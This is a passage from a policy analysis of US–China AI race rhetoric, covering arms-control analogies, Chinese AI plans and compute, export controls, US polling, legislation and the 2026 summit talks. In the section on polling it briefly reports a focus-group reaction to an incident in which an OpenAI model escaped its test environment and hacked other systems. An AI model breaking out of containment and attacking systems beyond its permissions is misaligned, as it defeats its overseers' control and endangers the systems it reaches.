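Reagan had changed as well. From January 1984 he spoke publicly about the interests Americans and Russians shared. In his memoirs he wrote that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were truly afraid of the United States. Kennedy and Nixon also softened their language before they signed agreements. Hostile language may have been an obstacle to agreement, but it is equally possible that these presidents softened their language because they had already decided to negotiate.

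Alarm about a rival seems to leave a moderate president less room to compromise, but it may give a hawkish one more. Reagan's hostile record may have helped the INF Treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5, because few senators could accuse him of being soft on Moscow. Carter had no such protection when he sought approval for SALT II in 1979.

### How far AI resembles missiles

The 1972 agreements depended on satellites, which could count missile silos. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Limits on AI would therefore need something closer to the on-site inspections that the superpowers did not accept until 1987.

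Missiles also had almost no commercial value, so no company lost customers when the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s. AI chips have both military and civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to control costly military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses.

Aircraft between the world wars may be a better comparison. The great powers limited their battleships in the 1920s because a battleship under construction was easy to see. They failed to limit air forces because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments could in principle have solved a similar problem with armies by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That was never a realistic option, and a ban on all large data centres is unlikely too.

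In one respect, limits on AI may be easier to agree on than limits on missiles. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier to accept at sites that belong to civilian companies and hold few other secrets. Many data centres fit this description better than a missile factory does, provided their owners keep military work elsewhere.

Timing makes missiles easier to limit than AI. A new missile took years to develop and did not speed up the design of the next one. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the time available to respond shrinks as chips accumulate.

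The Cold War agreements also left both countries with thousands of nuclear weapons. A Soviet government that hid a hundred SS-20s would have gained something, but it still could not have conquered the United States, so the United States could accept inspections that might miss a few missiles. Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage cannot accept as much undetected cheating on an AI agreement, unless they believe that nuclear weapons would still deter a rival with superintelligence.

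## Is China racing, and did American race talk make it do so?

Critics of race rhetoric think the United States is repeating with AI a mistake it made in the early 1960s, when it built missiles to close a gap that did not exist. They say China is not trying to win the contest that American officials describe, and they also tend to argue that American talk is pushing China into it. These two claims need different evidence, because China could be racing for reasons of its own, and American pressure could have changed Chinese policy without starting a race to AGI.

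### What Beijing's plans ask for

China's most detailed AI policy is the "AI+" Initiative of August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) told ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, welfare and public administration. It set targets for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Transformer points out that the text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

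The government went slightly further in the *15th Five-Year Plan*, which China's legislature passed in March 2026. In it, the government promised to encourage work on AI agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no important national policy document had mentioned AGI before, although the 2017 AI plan had listed mathematical models of general AI as a research topic. The Chinese term is also milder than the English one, because it translates as "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that thinks like a person.

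In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan notes that the Chinese government left AGI out of its 2026 work report. She takes this to mean that officials consider AGI worth researching but not urgent. In the five-year plan, the government used much stronger language about chips, promising "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and other core technologies. It also set deadlines for adopting AI but gave no date for general AI.

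China is ahead of America in adopting some technologies and behind in adopting others. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang told DigiChina that driverless taxis had reached more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones by March 2026. But Chinese organisations used cloud computing about half as much as American ones.

### The labs and their chips

The heads of China's AI companies are more ambitious than its planners. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu also say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including its stock-market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, by Transformer's count.

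They also have far fewer chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For this estimate, researchers at Epoch AI counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside.

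The estimate is uncertain, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre regions and found just two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Growth also looks slow, because Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects the site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

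The compute gap between the two countries as a whole is narrower. In November 2026 Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio at nine to one.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than these figures might suggest. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China's latest advances had put more pressure on American companies. According to reporting by The Information, summarised in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that the American lead was three to six months. They thought it could grow to nine if American labs completely stopped Chinese ones from training on their models' outputs. Wang's figure was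 already six to nine months.

Some Chinese progress also relied on chips outside China. Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres, which were vital to training its Kimi K3 model. The American rule of November 2026 threatens that access.

### The case that China is racing anyway

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disputes the view that Chinese leaders care only about practical uses of AI. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI was "a key strategic lever" for taking the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Local governments have explicitly named AGI as a goal. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures to support AGI research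 in 2023, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

The local programmes are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI. The argument that AGI is central to national strategy is weaker. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and it counts the AI+ targets for agents as "applied AGI". By that standard, almost any plan to use modern AI would be a plan for AGI.

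Many of the projects also follow a different route from the American one. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, doubts that training ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and thinks AGI will need to interact with the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a trial of this approach in Wuhan and warns that outsiders have paid it little attention. The approach could succeed, but the government would probably have set a deadline if it believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate all the others.

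Military plans are a stronger reason to speak of a contest. Chinese strategists hope AI will help their armed forces catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. According to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in tighter controls, those forces are already buying Chinese AI systems and have used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Two countries can compete over drones and hacking without either rushing to build AGI, but an American general facing those drones would have reason to call it a race, regardless of what the AI+ text omits.

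Chinese officials also use competitive language. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's collection, finds "striking similarities" between the five-year plan and the American AI Action Plan. Chinese planners write of storming "heavily fortified positions" and of winning the initiative amid "fierce international competition". The military metaphors are weaker evidence of racing than the reference to international competition, because Chinese officials have also declared battles against poverty and pollution.

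### Could a chip shortage be hiding a race?

A country that wanted to race but could not get enough chips would look much like one that was not trying. The figures for Horinger are therefore weak evidence of China's intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have fewer chips and less capital, so it would make no sense for them to put everything into larger models. They might do so if they had more of both.

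Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is more revealing, because a government in a desperate hurry to reach AGI would have let in every chip that Washington allowed. Beijing left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips had roughly seven times Horinger's estimated computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

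Officials did let companies buy some H200s for training, so they cared about advanced models to some extent. They may also have wanted a secure chip industry for a longer contest, and feared that Washington would cut off supplies again. The refusal is good evidence against a sprint, but it doesn't show that China has given up on leading in AI.

There is also little sign of a single national project. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in DigiChina that the government wants to connect data centres across the country, but mainly to use idle chips. Scattered centres are much better for serving customers than for training one enormous model. The five-year plan does call for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which could be an early step towards concentrating computing power.

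On this evidence, China is competing hard in chips, military AI and the everyday use of AI, and several of its companies are trying to build AGI. The claim that the Chinese state is rushing to reach AGI first is not well supported, though this could change. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that the idea of AI improving itself is gaining influence among Beijing's top policymakers.

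### American pressure and Chinese decisions since 2014

If American race talk caused China's policies, the talk should have come before them. The table lists American statements and controls alongside Chinese decisions on chips, AI and safety.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **2014–15** | Little official talk of an AI race | Launches a state chip fund of about 139 billion yuan, then the Made in China 2025 industrial plan |
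| **2017** | Sam Altman of OpenAI tells intelligence officials that China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Aims to become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| **2018–19** | Bars sales to the telecoms company ZTE for three months, then restricts sales to Huawei | Xi calls AI a strategic lever; a second chip fund raises about 204 billion yuan |
| **2021** | A national commission warns that China could overtake the United States in AI | Adopts a five-year plan with six mentions of AI |
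| **2022–23** | Imposes the October 2022 chip controls and tightens them a year later | Issues rules for generative AI; Xi proposes a Global AI Governance Initiative |
| **2024** | Restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory | Launches a third chip fund of 344 billion yuan; party leaders call for a system of AI safety oversight |
| **2025** | Blocks the H20, then allows it; publishes the AI Action Plan | Issues a global governance plan and the AI+ Initiative; tells companies to avoid Nvidia chips |
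| **2026** | Restricts Chinese use of overseas data centres | Adopts a five-year plan with 52 mentions of AI; announces a world AI organisation |

As Anthropic points out, Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the American export controls of October 2022. But the third chip fund, the only one launched after the controls, was about as large as the first two together, and the controls may well explain some of that increase. The second fund was also larger than the first, and it followed the American actions against ZTE and Huawei, which had little to do with AGI.

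It is harder to attribute AI's rise on the Chinese agenda to American pressure, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the October 2022 controls and governments everywhere began paying more attention to AI. China's own success could also have raised its ambitions. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes a new air of confidence in China's latest plan. In it, the researcher Meicen Sun says that five years earlier Chinese science officials mostly wanted not to fall too far behind.

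China also kept adding AI rules as American race talk grew louder. Besides the measures in the table, a group of leading Chinese institutions launched a government-supported counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025. This counts against the view that race talk makes Beijing abandon regulation. But Chinese rules on generative AI also censor political speech, so more rules do not necessarily mean more caution about dangerous models. The State Council had been working on a general AI law since 2023, according to The Wire China, but two years later the AI+ text contained only a promise to "advance legislative work".

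### Words or controls?

Race talk and export controls have mostly increased together, so their effects are hard to separate, but at a few moments one came without the other.

In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories, before AGI was a common subject in American policy. Huawei had to turn to a Chinese manufacturer for its advanced chips. In this case, an export control changed what a Chinese company did, and talk of an AI race played little part.

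In 2025 American race talk grew louder while the Trump administration loosened controls on some chips. Beijing kept steering companies towards domestic suppliers. Chinese officials might have been reacting to the talk, or they might have expected Washington to reverse its policy again, as it had done twice over the H20.

Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction is the clearest case of American words affecting a Chinese decision. It helped turn Beijing against the H20. But Lutnick was talking about dependence, not a race to AGI, and his words were more alarming because Washington had just lifted its own block on the chip.

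Most of the other evidence is about export controls. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told DigiChina that the Chinese government wrote its previous five-year plan before the broad American controls and treated chips as part of ordinary modernisation. The new plan emphasises removing bottlenecks and relying on Chinese suppliers far more. Schaefer thinks the controls are also pushing officials to get more out of the chips China already has.

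Other policies give Chinese chipmakers more customers. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. Some data centres that use Chinese AI processors have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the government had finished the plan, partly because public customers increasingly expected it.

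Anthropic replies that there is little sign of these efforts threatening the American lead in chips. That may be true even if the controls made China try harder. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) argue that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, because export controls limit its growth. Memory is a large part of Huawei's problem. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

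The export controls have therefore probably made self-sufficiency in chips more urgent for Beijing but, by keeping compute scarce, made an American-style race to AGI less practical. It is reasonable to blame Washington for intensifying China's chip drive, though not for starting it. The evidence that Washington's rhetoric drew China into a race for AGI is much weaker, partly because there is so little evidence that China is in one.

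### What Chinese participants say

Race talk could still have affected arguments inside China without changing chip policy. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

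The remark bears directly on the question, but it is weak evidence because it comes second-hand from one unnamed person, in an article that argues against the race narrative. Chinese participants at such meetings also have a reason to blame Washington. The remark was not an obvious official talking point, though, because it implied that guardrails have opponents inside China. Those opponents could plausibly have used the American plan to argue for going faster, but the remark includes no example of a rule that officials dropped or weakened as a result.

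Other Chinese testimony, such as Xiao's argument that race talk deepens mistrust, is on the record but less specific. Ng says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Both work on international AI governance and know the people involved, so their views deserve some weight. But their work depends on dialogue with Americans, and neither describes a decision that race talk changed.

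Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also worked on the research behind Transformer's article, makes a similar argument in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. But several of their examples are actions rather than rhetoric. The United States and its partners left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. A researcher at that academy would have good reason to distrust American offers of cooperation even if no American official had used the word "race".

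The best evidence would be internal Chinese documents in which officials cited American statements as a reason to spend more or regulate less. Interviews with several people who took part in the same decision would also help, especially if they otherwise disagreed about the United States.

### China's proposals for global governance

Chinese leaders present their country as the alternative to an American race. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, the Chinese government released its own proposals for global cooperation. The text, published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good". Such a document takes more than three days to write, so the contrast was partly a coincidence of timing.

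Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time in July 2026. He said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). He also announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* (2026).

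These proposals are also a way of competing. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes Xi's approach as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. In the five-year plan, the government says it will develop technical standards with other countries and speed up the growth of open-source systems, which would help Chinese models spread. American officials have similar hopes for their own technology exports.

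In the AI+ text, the State Council offers to assess risks jointly with other countries and to help poorer ones develop AI, but it does not propose a limit on AI's capabilities. A country short of chips has much to gain from treating AI as a shared good, so China's support for cooperation does not show whether it would accept limits on its own models.

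## Does race language change what voters and legislators accept?

American race talk may have had little effect on China's AI plans, but its main audience is American. The claim that it makes agreed limits harder to reach holds only if it turns that audience against such limits, or at least leads it to punish politicians who propose them. The claim that it helps build export-control coalitions depends on domestic opinion less directly, through senators who are more willing to put pressure on allies when they fear China.

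### The 2019 experiment

The most direct test is also one of the oldest. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a randomised survey experiment on Americans, which researchers then at Oxford published in January 2019. They told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

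- **Stay ahead:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- **War risk:** an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the same warning about war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then responded to two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

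On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between their answers was only -0.05, so someone's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. This counts against the second claim, which implies that people who want to compete with China will not want to make agreements with it.

The "stay ahead" article had little effect. The war-risk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives.

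The experiment does not establish that race talk is harmless or that warnings about war are powerful. The comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an argument to race talk, not the effect of race talk itself. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war and did little. Perhaps people trusted Musk more then, or perhaps the one large effect was partly luck, since the experiment tested for six (three articles and two statements). Reading a single article is also unlikely to have the same effect as hearing years of speeches.

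### Tests since 2019

No later experiment seems to have repeated this one, but several have tested parts of the question.

The best evidence that the China argument works comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. At first, 66 percent of Americans in its survey preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent, still ahead of support for developing AI as fast as possible, which rose to 33 percent. That is a big shift for a few survey questions, but the survey had no comparison group, and people who hear the same question twice with a strong hint in between may guess what the pollster wants.

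Warnings about catastrophe do not reliably have the opposite effect to race language. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst in every demographic group.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report on focus groups held in July and August 2026, may help explain why. Conservatives were not very impressed by warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but they were much more worried after hearing about a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems.

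Some of the conservative men in these groups feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of the men with this fear supported a binding international agreement. This is the opposite of what the second claim predicts, but it makes sense because someone who worries that China will ignore the rules has a reason to want rules that China must follow. But a few men in focus groups cannot show how common this view is.

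Only one experiment appears to have tested officials, Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). In late 2021 they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly varying the message. Some legislators received a story, such as one about growing competition with China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received expert information, or only a description of the organisation sending the email. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

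In the experiment with state legislators, stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the plain description. But economic and geopolitical messages did no better than social and ethical ones in either party, which suggests that the word "China" has no special effect on legislators. However, the experiment measured clicks, which require much less commitment than votes, and it did not isolate the effect of China because the geopolitical messages also covered economics. State legislators also have little to do with foreign policy.

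Washington may be different. Schiff, one of the same researchers, found in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that social and ethical problems had received minimal attention compared with economic and geopolitical ones in setting the federal AI agenda.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

Polls can make Americans seem either determined to beat China in AI or largely indifferent. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a must-win contest. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that fewer than half of Americans consider leadership very important. American Compass (2026), which campaigns for a complete ban on advanced chip sales to China, commissioned a YouGov survey with a more direct question about winning. *Voters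 Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes the results of a Change Research poll in which voters had to choose between the lead and stricter rules.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
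| American Compass, 1–5 May 2026, 1,000 registered voters | How important is it to win the AI race with China? | 32% very; 18% somewhat; 10% not important; 25% "AI is not a race" |
| Swartz, 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might cede its lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |

RAND's and Pew's results are closer than their headline figures. In Pew's sample, 77 percent thought leadership was at least somewhat important, close to RAND's 72 percent. About 45 percent of RAND's sample gave a 9 or a 10, close to Pew's 43 percent. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the two surveys may have measured almost the same opinion, so they are not evidence that enthusiasm for the race fell between 2025 and 2026.

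American Compass let voters reject the premise of the question, and a quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race because "everyone benefits from technological progress". RAND and Pew offered no such answer, so people who dislike the whole idea of a race could only express that with a low score. But the American Compass option combines two opinions, and some people may have picked it because it sounds pleasant.

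Voters' answers depend most on whether the question includes a trade-off. In March 2025, Change Research found that most voters wanted to keep the American lead in AI and slow China's development of it, but most also preferred stricter safety rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

Acceptance also depends on how much people are asked to give up. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 percent of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were still split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. "Slow down and fall behind" sounds like losing, unlike "stricter rules," which sounds like ordinary government. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

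In a poll reported in October (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

Believing that China is ahead in AI does not seem to cause panic either. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced and 12 percent thought the United States was.

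### Polls on agreements with China

Most of these questions are about the United States holding back alone. An agreed limit would also hold China back, so someone who rejects unilateral restraint might well accept it.

American Compass's survey comes closer to this with a question about trade. It found that 58 percent of voters wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, but voters also wanted Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation at his meeting with Xi that month, by 66 percent to 12 percent. Even the strongest China hawks, who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales to China, favoured such a deal by 55 percent to 24 percent. This looks a lot like the 2019 result, with many voters wanting both to restrict China and to bargain with it, although a trade deal is not an arms-control treaty.

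The race argument also had limited appeal among supporters of chip restrictions. When American Compass asked them for the most convincing reason, fewer than one in five chose the argument that the country is in a race and needs the biggest possible lead. More chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government. RAND found that people who knew more about AI were no more worried than others about China leading in it, and inferred that the worry comes from general views of China.

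Americans are less enthusiastic about international AI rules than people in some other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese people preferred national rules.

Distrust may be a bigger obstacle to agreed limits than the wish to win the AI race. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. Good inspections might reduce that distrust, but calmer language would not do much to change it.

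### The China argument in state and federal law

Companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation before most voters had thought about AI. In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the US restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill requiring developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed it anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing mainly that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. The China argument may have strengthened the opposition, but it was not the reason Newsom gave.

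A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Race talk in Washington was louder by then, but it did not stop these states from regulating AI. Both laws require less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Lobbying probably helped to weaken them, and the China argument was part of that lobbying.

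The argument seems to have done better in Congress. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that technology lobbyists reversed a push for regulation there by warning that strict safety rules would give away the American advantage. Senior legislators of both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals.

Legislators who use race language can still disagree about policy. Abiri notes that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Cruz later led the Senate campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, and Cantwell fought it.

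The House version of the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. According to the advocacy group ARI, state legislators from across the country signed a letter against the moratorium, following one from 40 state attorneys general. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal. Still, the China argument did not keep the Republican majority united, even though its members often talked about the race.

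Supporters of overriding state protections tried again later in 2025 with the annual defence bill. Adam Thierer told Congress that the country needed a national framework to have enough computing power to compete with China (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*). Conservatives were divided. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* accepted the goal of beating China but argued against the override. It cited a poll in which 57 percent of Americans opposed adding the override to the defence bill and 19 percent supported it. Congress left the override out of the bill.

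### Trump's executive order of 2026

The clearest recent case in which the argument seems to have changed a decision came on 21 May 2026, when President Trump called off the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony. Under the draft, AI companies could let the government examine their most advanced models for security flaws before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that participation was voluntary and that the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

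Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, who had already left his job as AI czar, had phoned him that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead.

It is hard to know whether China was Trump's real reason, since another source said that he "just hates regulation". On 2 June he signed a version of the order without a ceremony. It gave the government up to 30 days to review a model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*), whereas the draft had allowed 90. If the China argument did persuade Trump, it delayed a voluntary scheme by 12 days and perhaps shortened the reviews.

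### What campaigns chose to say

Campaigns spend a lot of money finding out what persuades voters, so their advertisements are useful, if indirect, evidence of whether race language works. The largest AI network in the 2026 elections was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its stated aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A rival network, Public First, has Anthropic's support and wants stronger safeguards.

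Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future could easily have paid for a national campaign about China, but the advertisements its money paid for included one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". This is weaker evidence than it seems about how voters respond to race language, because the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for these networks also mostly avoided mentioning cryptocurrency in 2024.

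The AI networks also avoided close contests. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

The AI super PACs' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation.

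Many Democrats openly ran against the technology industry. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for tougher rules, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Most of the advertisements were about data centres, the cost of living or political corruption, and a warning about China does little to address a voter's anger about an electricity bill.

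### Persuasion or cover?

Politicians who already oppose a rule can use China as a patriotic excuse for a decision they may really have made to please donors or because they dislike regulation. Voters only have to find the excuse acceptable, which is easier to achieve than changing their minds about AI.

Leung (2025), in *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.‑China Free Trade*, describes something similar in trade policy between 2001 and 2022. Leung argues that some companies lobbied against trade with China and helped legislators limit voter backlash by presenting the issue as a response to harmful Chinese behaviour.

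Companies use the race argument in ways that suggest it is a pretext. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. When a company gives the same reason for everything it wants, there is good reason to doubt it. Still, the moratorium shows that Samm Sacks was exaggerating when she told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

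The evidence that race talk has persuaded the public is weak. Voters shifted somewhat when pollsters raised the Chinese threat, but most still wanted safety rules, and the people with the most to gain from persuading them mostly advertised on other issues. The idea that race talk gives elites political cover fits the evidence better, especially where a few people can make a decision without much public attention. That explanation is not proven, because a senator who sincerely fears China and one who wants an excuse would give the same speech. Researchers might be able to distinguish the two by looking at private records, or at votes on rules that donors want but that would help China.

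Voters therefore look like less of an obstacle to agreed limits than politicians often suggest. But they have not yet heard a campaign against an actual agreement with Beijing. SALT II lost support in the Senate during years of attacks, and opponents of an AI treaty would start with a public that already expects China to cheat. A better experiment would describe a specific agreement to Americans and randomly vary whether they first hear that the country is in a race and whether inspectors would check China's compliance.

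## What the US–China talks of 2026 show

In 2026 American officials kept promising to win the AI race, tightened chip controls and negotiated with Beijing about AI, sometimes in the same week. The talks achieved less than some headlines suggested, but they didn't fail, so fear of a rival doesn't make every kind of agreement impossible.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi first met in 2026 in May, when Trump went to Beijing on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. They agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn. They also set up a trade council, and the economic officials who handled trade would later handle AI too.

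By September, fear of AI had become a political issue in the United States. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic resigned over risks he considered reckless, and that a senior safety researcher there put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 percent. Such worries had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

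Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before the summit, Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump played down expectations on 24 September, the second day of Xi's visit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that "super intelligence" (SI), his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position. Xi said the same day that the two countries should make sure AI was "always under human control". His statement was vague, but it did not call for leaving things as they are, as Trump's account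 would suggest.

### Two versions of the September agreement

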